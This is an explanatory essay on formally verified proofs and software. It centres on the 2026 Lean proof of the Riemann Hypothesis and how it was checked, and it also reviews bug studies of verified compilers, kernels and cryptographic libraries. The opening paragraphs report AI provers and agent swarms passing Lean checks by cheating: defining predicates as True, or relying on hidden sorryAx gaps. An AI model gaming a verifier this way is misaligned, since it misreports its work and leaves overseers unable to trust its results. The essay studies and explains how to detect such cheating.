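Developers often train or run AI provers by rewarding whatever Lean accepts, which also rewards proofs that pass by a trick. One trick is to change a definition. If someone defines `IsOdd n` as `True`, every number counts as odd, and the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd has a one-step proof that uses no suspicious axioms.

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026) describes a group of AI agents that used shortcuts of this kind. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that 34 of the group's 71 Lean tasks passed by using a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. The figure comes from a single group, so it shows that such cheating can be common but not how common it usually is.

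Another trick relies on `sorry`, the word that Lean users type in place of a proof they have not written. According to Lean's manual, the axiom behind it, `sorryAx`, can prove anything. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested a small model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on 659 problems from a university mathematics competition. With 128 attempts per problem and a search that favoured promising lines of proof, the model appeared to solve 44. But 19 of those proofs depended on `sorryAx`. They relied on a bug in which a failed tactic left a gap without the usual warning, so the code compiled and a scan for the word "sorry" found nothing. Vamshi and Yang found the gaps by having Lean list each theorem's axioms.

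The same model without the search procedure had 8 such proofs among 18. Vamshi and Yang ran the same audit on two other models and found none. DeepSeek's developers had themselves reported the bug in 2025. The figure of 19 out of 44 comes from one old model and a known flaw, so it would be wrong to quote it as the failure rate of AI-written proofs, but it does show that a successful build is not enough.

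Anyone can detect a hidden placeholder by listing the axioms. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that this does not reveal a shortcut in a definition, which changes what the theorem means rather than how someone proved it. Readers have to check the definitions and know which ones matter. Nielsen found that the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis defines a certain geometric condition as `True`, and concluded that the code proves only a tautology. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) responds by tracing the condition through the compiled proof. The final theorem has the intended statement and depends only on Lean's standard axioms. A condition defined as `True` gives a proof no information, so everything the kernel needed to accept the proof must have come from elsewhere. A trivial definition is harmless inside a proof, but not in the statement or in anything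 the statement depends on.

Many mismatches are honest mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman that found hundreds of defects in the collections of Lean problems researchers use to test AI provers, including missing assumptions and conditions that nothing can satisfy. People also overstate correct proofs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's review of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages, using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved.

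### Fixing the statement before the proof

The best protection is for people other than the proof's author to write and review the formal statement before anyone has a proof. Someone who writes both the statement and its proof may, even unintentionally, choose definitions that make the proof work, so Fukui argues that such statements deserve extra scrutiny. A company that writes the specification for its own AI system is in the same position. Fukui regards the people who wrote Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis, years before the proof, as its real referees.

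Lean's users discussed how to do this more widely in December 2025. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, proposed "challenge files" for open problems. Each would state a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, using only Mathlib definitions, so that everyone had the same target. Formal Conjectures came close, but another participant, Joseph Myers, pointed out that it had over 4,000 lines of its own definitions. Google DeepMind was paying a mathematician, Yaël Dillies, to work on moving such definitions into Mathlib. The Hodge proposal, with its 10,000 lines, suggests the backlog may grow faster than people can review it.

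Comparator can check a submitted proof against a challenge file, but some challenges let the solver fill in part of the statement. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition A, meant to be either `True` or `False`, and a proof that A holds exactly when some conjecture does. A solver could choose the conjecture itself as A and prove the equivalence immediately. Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver supplies a definition.

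People can also test a definition by proving familiar facts about it. With Guu's faulty `IsPrime`, an attempt to prove that 2 is prime would fail and expose the mistake. Myers described this as proving enough about a definition to be confident that it means what its author intended. Such tests work best for objects that mathematicians already know well.

Famous problems can get this attention because many people care about them. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow said an ordinary lemma in a new paper was considerably harder to handle. An average referee would struggle to confirm that the lemma in Lean matches the one in the text, even if the author is honest and helpful. Chow suggested setting that problem aside for now. The October release made the problem more pressing because it contained hundreds of theorems whose formal statements nobody had agreed on in advance.

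### How people vetted the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ(s). If the real part of s is greater than 1, then ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Written a little more simply, Mathlib's definition is:

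```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, every point where ζ is zero, apart from 1 and the negative even numbers, has real part ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests each condition by removing it. Without the condition excluding negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ is zero at −2, whose real part is not ½.

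The condition that s is not 1 excludes a point where the zeta function goes to infinity and so has no value. In Lean, however, a function must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction involves the fraction 1/(1 − s), which becomes 1/0 at s = 1, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. This gives the formal zeta function an unintended value at 1.

The first formal version of the hypothesis did not exclude s = 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if the accidental value there had been 0, then s = 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to mathematics. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who wrote the construction, calculated the value as (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant, approximately 0.577. This is about −0.977, so the original version was safe only by luck. Mathlib now excludes s = 1 anyway,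 though the two versions are provably equivalent in Lean.

After the proof appeared, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file with nothing but this statement and used two independent tools to confirm that the new theorem matched it. Sutherland went further, as Fukui recounts, and used formal proofs that the hypothesis is equivalent to inequalities in ordinary arithmetic. One of these, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, involves σ(n), the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly if

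σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

for every positive whole number n. For n = 6, the divisors 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 12, and the right-hand side is about 12.83. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of zeta can look at this inequality, which doesn't mention zeta at all. If the definition had been seriously wrong, it would be surprising for anyone to have proved the equivalence.

### The statements about L-functions

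The same release includes theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Each has the form χ(1)/1ˢ + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …, where the character χ is a repeating pattern of coefficients. The generalized Riemann Hypothesis is that every zero of these functions with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. Mathlib already defined the functions, but Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who released the proof, supplied the three statements about them. Those statements therefore lacked the years of scrutiny that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis had received.

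Two of the statements also depend on a small detail, that the real part of s must be strictly greater than 0. If Alpöge had written "at least 0" instead, the general statement would have been false. For example, the pattern with coefficient 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones has the L-function (1 − 2⁻ˢ) · ζ(s). This function is zero whenever 2⁻ˢ = 1, which happens at s = 2πik/ln 2 for every whole number k, and all of these points have real part 0. Artificial Wasteland shows that the version restricted to "primitive" characters, those that do not come from a shorter repeating pattern, would also have been false, because of a zero at s = 0.

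Alpöge wrote the inequalities correctly, and a number theorist can check all three statements in a few minutes because they are short and use Mathlib's definitions. Relying on the author's own wording is therefore a small risk here, unlike in the classification of finite simple groups.

The Mathlib definitions that a formal statement relies on can change even if the statement itself doesn't. When Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a shorter version of the proof on 25 November, the file of statements was byte-for-byte identical to the original, but it used a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions matched but some lower-level ones differed, and noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. Artificial Wasteland ran its 32 small theorems about the statements against both versions, and all passed. This makes a change of meaning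 unlikely but does not prove that the statements are equivalent.

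## The Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026, certified before it was understood

The Riemann Hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it matters because, if true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The hypothesis implies that a standard formula for the number of primes up to x has an error of less than (√x · ln x) / (8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. For x equal to one million, that allows an error of about 550. The formula predicts about 78,628 primes, and the true number is 78,498, so the actual error is about 130.

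On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, accompanied by a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Fukui reports that Alpöge left the argument out because he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the proof and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. He did have written versions, which Torres says ran to more than 250,000 pages.

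Alpöge could describe the starting idea. Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's method for proving it uses a function that vanishes many times over at certain points, which limits how many such points there can be. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. Alpöge looked for one in "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and Claude suggested chaining about √X of them to study the primes up to X. Tao's first impression, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that the argument uses the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and symmetry.

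### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, compiled the whole archive on the day of the release and kept a public record of the results. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled it next. The table lists Sutherland's main checks in the order they finished.

| Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Problem it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compiling all 175,187 files | Missing or broken code |
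| about 18:17 | Putting every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | A result that the project's own code had slipped past the kernel |
| 19:05 | Running nanoda, a separately written checker, on the exported proof | A bug in Lean's kernel that nanoda does not share |
| 21:19 | Running con-leche, a checker with its own correctness proof, on the exported proof | A mistake that the other checkers have in common, or a flaw in Lean's logic |
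| 21:19 | Using con-leche to compare the five main theorems with a separate file of statements | A changed theorem or definition |
| about 21:55 | Running lean4lean, a further checker, on every compiled file | A kernel bug in code that lean4lean did not copy |

The five theorems are the Riemann Hypothesis and four others, including the same claim for all Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland also had Lean list the axioms the theorems depend on and found only the three standard ones. Five files exceeded lean4lean's usual limit on the number of steps and passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

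The proof builds on Mathlib, so an altered copy of that library could have given the zeta function a different meaning. Sutherland compared the 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. He also checked that the file of statements had the same digital fingerprint as one that other participants had published. When he updated the record at 22:05, two checks were still running: comparator, the main tool for matching a proof to a statement, and Lean's own kernel on the exported proof.

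The Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement at 13:55 the next day, about 21 hours after Sutherland finished compiling. They certified the proof on four grounds, which correspond to the questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. The formal statement is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people had reported compiling the code, and had obtained the same exported proof.
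3. Comparator and con-leche both confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by third parties had accepted the exported proof.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis but did not certify the other four theorems, although Sutherland's checks covered all five. A likely reason is that their first ground for confidence did not apply to those four, since Alpöge had written the statements about L-functions himself.

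Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks on servers at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that they finished without errors on 21 November, and he supplies the scripts and a dated log so that others can rerun the checks.

### What people still had to take on trust

Very few people can repeat all of this. Even the fastest check, with con-leche, needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, and comparator needs twice that. A well-equipped university department has machines with that much memory, but most individuals do not, so they have to trust those who ran the checks. The published fingerprints let anyone with an ordinary computer confirm that they have downloaded the same file as Sutherland, but not that the proof in it is valid.

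Most people also can't judge the formal statement. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll wrote its definition of the zeta function. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), they describe using their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. A badly wrong definition would probably have made that proof fail. But readers who know no number theory can't assess this evidence, so they have to trust the experts.

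Claude had also written the checker con-leche and its correctness proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. Both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A skeptic of Anthropic could object that the company's model wrote the proof, wrote one of the checkers and reported the results. This isn't a strong reason for doubt, because people wrote nanoda and Lean's kernel, and anyone with a big enough machine can type Sutherland's few commands by hand. It would still be worth having a few people repeat the checks without Claude.

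Alpöge's reputation helped attract the volunteers. Maier points out that people claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis every year and that nearly all of them are wrong, but Alpöge had been a junior fellow at Harvard and was known as a serious number theorist.

### A proof by a human author, released the same day

Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, responded to Alpöge's announcement by posting a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. In it, Masullo also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Vakil explains that another Stanford mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been studying the draft for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before announcing anything.

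About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in the draft with the help of AI models. According to the news agency IANS (2026), Vakil said these would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision".

The two releases gave outsiders very different evidence. On 20 November, anyone who wanted to know whether Alpöge's proof worked could look at Sutherland's results, and with a large computer could reproduce them, but for Masullo's argument they had little more than Vakil's faith in Conrad's judgement. It would still be unfair to treat this as a contest, since Vakil released the draft early only because of Alpöge's announcement, and even Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap that took a year to repair. The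 certification of Alpöge's proof doesn't show that Masullo's argument is valid, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. If Masullo can repair the argument, mathematicians will have a proof of the hypothesis that was written for people to read.

### Accountability and corporate power

The sharpest criticism came from the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dated the day of the release. The association objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. It accused AI companies of promoting values that put technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding. In its view, this way of producing proofs seems designed to excuse people from responsibility for scientific work, while scientists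 come to depend on machines the companies control.

The association also regards AI systems that can do deep mathematics as instruments of power. It argues that a few companies now hold scientific power without democratic oversight, and that such power leads to other kinds that can threaten human lives. It says these companies use milestones such as the Riemann Hypothesis to publicize the superintelligence they want to build. The association adds that the hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics for over a century, and that an unreadable proof does not advance understanding in the same way.

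The doubt about correctness is the weakest part of this criticism. Nobody can be completely certain of any long proof, and the referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture gave up at 99 per cent certainty. The association was also writing before most of the checks had finished. Its complaint about responsibility is stronger. When Katz found a step he could not follow in Wiles's proof, he asked Wiles. Nobody, including Alpöge, could reliably answer a similar question about one of Alpöge's 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities have since put their names to the claim that the theorem is proved, so somebody is accountable for that claim. Tao also notes that mathematicians can at least ask a human author for help in working out the argument. But nobody yet answers for the argument as the author of an ordinary paper does.

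Better checkers cannot resolve the complaint about power, because a proof can be flawless even if a company influenced when the world learned of it. People can check this proof without Anthropic's permission or machines, but Alpöge found it with an internal model that outsiders could not use. He also discussed with the company's leadership when he could announce it, and Torres quotes him as saying that there was "a constraint to respect".

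### Believing a proof and being convinced by it

A week before the release, Benjamin Friedman argued that believing Lean is an appeal to authority. He was writing about OpenAI's October papers, but his argument applies even better to the Riemann proof, which had no paper for people to study. Friedman does not dismiss formal verification, which he describes in his essay for Proofs and Prompts as a mechanical version of mathematicians' scepticism of one another and themselves. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who sees a deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step until compelled to accept it.

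Friedman objects that readers of a certificate get none of the benefit of that dialogue. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, someone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice tries to picture a line that crosses it three times. Failing to do so convinces them and improves their mental picture of lines and circles. According to Friedman, years of this habit explain how an eminent mathematician could identify in one conversation the conditions that Friedman and his adviser had needed months to find. If people leave all the testing to a proof checker, a proof may pass without improving anyone's intuition.

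This seems right about what mathematicians lose, but it does not show that they lack good reason to believe the theorem, since a doubter can repeat the check. But Friedman's description is accurate for people without a large computer or the knowledge to read the formal statement. They believe the Riemann Hypothesis because trustworthy people have told them that the proof passed the check.

Friedman's standard, that a person should study a result until personally convinced, has a long history in mathematics. Its best-known defence is William Thurston's 1994 paper *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had proposed the year before that mathematicians should label speculative results and keep them apart from proved ones. He argued that mathematicians exist to produce human understanding, not a quota of theorems, and that a proof is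 valuable mainly for what it makes people understand. He also thought that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about its ideas, rather than because they check formal arguments.

Thurston supported this with his own experience. In the 1970s he proved strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but wrote them up so tersely that few people could follow. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, partly because they believed he would leave little to prove. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought about them, and many people joined in.

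The Riemann proof counts against Thurston's claim about reliability, at least for a theorem with an agreed formal statement, because mathematicians became confident in the result before any person had thought through the argument. It also shows that knowing a theorem is true can be useful without understanding why. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, and proved that it always gives the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. Now that the hypothesis has been proved, people can rely on the test without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

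Thurston's claim about what mathematicians want has held up better. In March, *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog *Computational Complexity*, had raised a similar case by asking whether readers would be satisfied by a Lean proof of P ≠ NP that they could not understand. The reactions in November suggest that many would not be. Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were and put Alpöge's proof last, behind two results about the equations of fluid flow that came with papers. The joint statement ends by looking forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas.

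Fukui describes the gap between knowing that the theorem is true and knowing why as an "understanding debt". He argues that methods spread only through people's minds, so nobody can apply the chain of theta lifts to another problem until someone understands why it works. But an AI system that found the method might be able to apply it elsewhere without any person understanding it. If so, mathematicians could end up like Thurston's colleagues, watching someone else solve the remaining problems in their field.

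### The first attempts to understand it

So far mathematicians have kept working on the subject. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof on 21 November, written with help from three companies' AI models, and a 265-page version a day later. The guide covers only the zeta function. It deduces the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow the last part of the argument as ordinary mathematics but still has to rely on Lean for the rest.

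On 24 November Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project on Tao's blog. One of its goals is a human-readable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and its generalization.

The Lean proof became much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released *grh-lean*, which proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original, and 794 files instead of 175,187. Another edition, meant for reading, has about 300,000 lines. By the next day Rubinstein had run the compact edition through six kernels, and all six accepted it.

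The shorter proof is easier to check, but it was not yet understood. Fukui quotes its documentation as saying that no mathematician had read the proof through. Bartosz Naskręcki published a unit-by-unit reading of it on 26 November, but AI agents had produced the reading and no human had refereed it. A determined group of specialists could work through the shorter proof, which was hardly true of 17 million lines.

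The certification did not convince everyone. In *The Strange, Dark Tale*, Singal (2026) wrote on 1 December about a woman who had supposedly debunked the proof and about the many people who amplified her claims.

### Prizes, journals and general acceptance

The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, so a proof can win the prize only after it has been published, two years have passed, and it has been generally accepted. Alpöge has not yet published a paper, so the two years have apparently not begun, and the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2028.

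Fukui thinks these rules were written for a world in which nobody could check correctness directly. He proposes instead a public registry of formally stated problems, where anyone could submit a proof and a kernel would check it. That would settle whether a problem has been solved, but a prize committee also has to decide who solved it. This is difficult here because Claude proposed the decisive step and Alpöge says he does not fully understand the argument. Konstantin Kakaes took up the authorship question on 24 November in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI. The Clay rules may also have an unintended benefit. As Fukui notes, mathematicians get little credit for explaining someone else's proof, and a requirement to publish gives the claimant a million-dollar incentive to write a readable proof.

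A proof can gain general acceptance without being published in a journal. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the Clay problems, and never submitted it to a journal. Mathematicians accepted it after several teams wrote long accounts filling in the details, and the Clay Institute offered him the prize in 2010.

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture had the opposite fate. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor, and says roughly that c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. In 5 + 27 = 32, for instance, the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Their product is 30, so c is only slightly larger. Mochizuki posted four papers in 2012. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12 that they thought no small change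 could repair. Mochizuki rejected their criticism. In 2021 the journal of his own institute published the papers. He is its chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him made the decision. The wider community still does not accept the proof.

Friedman's standard helps little with such a dispute. Mochizuki, Scholze and Stix have all studied the argument, and only Mochizuki is convinced. A formal proof of Corollary 3.12 from definitions both sides accept would settle whether it follows, but nobody has produced one. Fukui acknowledges that this makes the comparison with Alpöge imperfect, because the two proofs never faced the same test. The dispute still shows that refereeing and publication can leave experts divided for years over a single step.

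Judging that a proof establishes an agreed statement is now the quick part of acceptance, and for the Riemann Hypothesis it took about a day. Two weeks later, mathematicians were still working out why the proof succeeds, and credit and the prize were still unsettled. The quick judgement depended on slow work that others had already finished, especially on Mathlib's definitions and the checkers. Breitner wrote on 3 December that "a few things had to fall into place" for con-leche to be ready. If Alpöge had released the same files in mid-July, Lean's kernel would still have had the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and there would have been no con-leche to run.

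## What verified software has and has not delivered

The Riemann Hypothesis is about numbers, so mathematicians could use a proof of it without running anything. People want a proof about a program because of what the program will do on real computers, where even a verified program can disappoint them. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis saw no objective evidence that verification worked as well as casual testing. The best evidence would come from comparing outages and break-ins among users of verified and unverified products that do the same job. Researchers have instead mostly looked for bugs in verified software and recorded where they found them.

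### Compilers tested on random programs

The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved in Coq that most of its translation into processor instructions preserves a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that can each have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

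"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a short function that compared 1 with 255, so the function's result was that 1 is greater.

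CompCert also produced wrong code, but the bugs were outside the part with proofs. Six were in its front end, which prepares the C code for the verified stages and had no proof at the time. One of them made a compiled program evaluate −1 ≤ 1 as false. Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. To reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, the compiler put −44,432 in an instruction that has room only for a signed 16-bit number, which cannot go below −32,768. The model did not include this limit, so the translation was correct for the modelled processor but not for the real one. The assembler, which runs next, caught the mistake.

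CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proofs to more of the front end. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error, even after six years of processor time. All the others had errors in the middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster.

This is strong evidence because CompCert went through the same kind of test as the other compilers. But Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, text strings or functions that call themselves, so it could not find errors in how CompCert handled them. CompCert also performs fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer opportunities for error.

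### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when machines crash or messages get lost. The protocols for this are hard to implement. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications and ran the systems while simulating network and disk faults.

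The researchers found 16 bugs in the verified systems. None was in a protocol, although they had searched specifically for protocol bugs. They also examined known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found many protocol errors, even in mature systems. This contrast is the study's best evidence that the proofs helped.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the proved protocol to the network and the disk. Nine of these made servers crash or hang. Verdi's server crashed when a request arrived in pieces, which the network allows. Verdi also deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose messages or deliver them twice. If a message was lost, users of the server it was sent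 to never saw that update.

Another of the eleven was in code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function listed the entries a server had missed, calling itself once for each entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory for these calls and crashed. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof did not take the size of the memory into account.

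Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that removes duplicate requests, and the altered system still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this requirement. The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar, where a check meant to detect inconsistent data could never fail.

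The last three bugs were in the tools that built and checked IronFleet, and two of them could have made the tools accept an incorrect program. One occurred when the operating system interrupted the checker at the wrong moment.

The faulty interface code and specifications typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for those parts and detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Their approach takes little effort, and it suggests that developers of verified software should focus most of their testing on interface code and specifications.

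### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In July 2009, seL4's developers finished a proof in Isabelle that its C code does exactly what its specification requires. The seL4 project has since proved that, in some configurations, the instructions the processor runs match the C code, so users of those configurations no longer have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that a program running on seL4 cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets without permission.

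seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust. On Arm processors this includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and about 1,200 lines that run while the system starts. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as modelled, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite it. The secrecy proof does not cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The developers admit that no proof can remove every assumption about the physical world, which was Fetzer's point in 1988.

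The seL4 project reports that since 2009 nobody has found a violation of the specification in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. It has found small defects in every category of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Configurations of seL4 without proofs still have defects, though fewer than ordinary software. The comparison between verified and unverified code is useful because the same careful community works on both, but it is imperfect because features such as running on several processors at once are harder to get right and also less likely to have proofs.

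Fifteen years without a known defect is weaker evidence on its own than it sounds. If defects were found at random at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in 15 years would be e^(−15r), or about 5 per cent for r = 0.2. The record therefore counts strongly against a rate above one defect every five years, but not against a lower one, so the proof is still the main reason to trust the code.

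In July 2026 the seL4 developers fixed a bug that could crash even verified configurations of the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. According to the release notes (seL4, 2026), a program with enough permissions could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory no longer in use, because the kernel did not check for this. Every earlier version had the bug. The proofs did not rule it out because they assumed that cache operations worked correctly. The same release fixed a flaw that let an attacker take over an unverified configuration, and several problems the developers had found while proving a new configuration correct.

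A later seL4 release followed an audit of the code that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 developers thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the issues. The audit concentrated on unproved code, so it does not show what the same scrutiny would find in the proved code.

Someone who installs seL4 does not necessarily get all these guarantees. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that not every configuration is verified and that a system's design and initial setup also matter. For example, a verified kernel keeps two programs apart only if nobody has given them permission to write to each other's memory.

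### The dispute over verified cryptography

Cryptographic code is well suited to verification because it is short and a public standard defines the correct output. In late 2025, users found that libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library maintained by the firm Cryspen, silently gave wrong results on some platforms. The error caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

On 5 February 2026 another security firm, Symbolic Software (2026), complained that Cryspen had fixed the bug without telling the public, despite advertising "the highest level of assurance". It also announced further flaws, including a 32-bit counter in hpke-rs that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The counter supplies a number that must never repeat under the same key, and a repeat can let an attacker read or forge messages. The counter's code had no proof.

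Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan admitted introducing the late-2025 bug, which was in unverified code that never ran on the machines used for testing. Bhargavan argued that verification lets reviewers concentrate on the unverified parts, and cited HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code. In nine years, they twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users found bugs more often than that in 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

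Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) disputed this with three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. The simplest involves rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands a compressed number x to 3,329 · x / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a programmer adds N/2 before dividing and then drops the remainder. Here N is 2ᵈ, so for d = 4 the specification should have added 8. It added 1,664, half of 3,329, which is the right amount for the reverse operation. With x = 0 and d = 4 this gives

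(3,329 · 0 + 1,664) / 16 = 104,

and the correct answer is 0.

The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. No sound checker would accept a proof of that lemma, and none had done so. The project's default settings let slow proofs pass unchecked, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned on the full check. Cryspen's documentation still listed the code as verified.

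In all three cases the library's running code was correct, so Bhargavan could fairly say that these were not bugs in the code. But this makes the documentation look worse, because code that correctly turns 0 into 0 cannot satisfy a specification that requires 104. Nobody could have completed the proof the documentation listed, and running it once would have exposed the problem.

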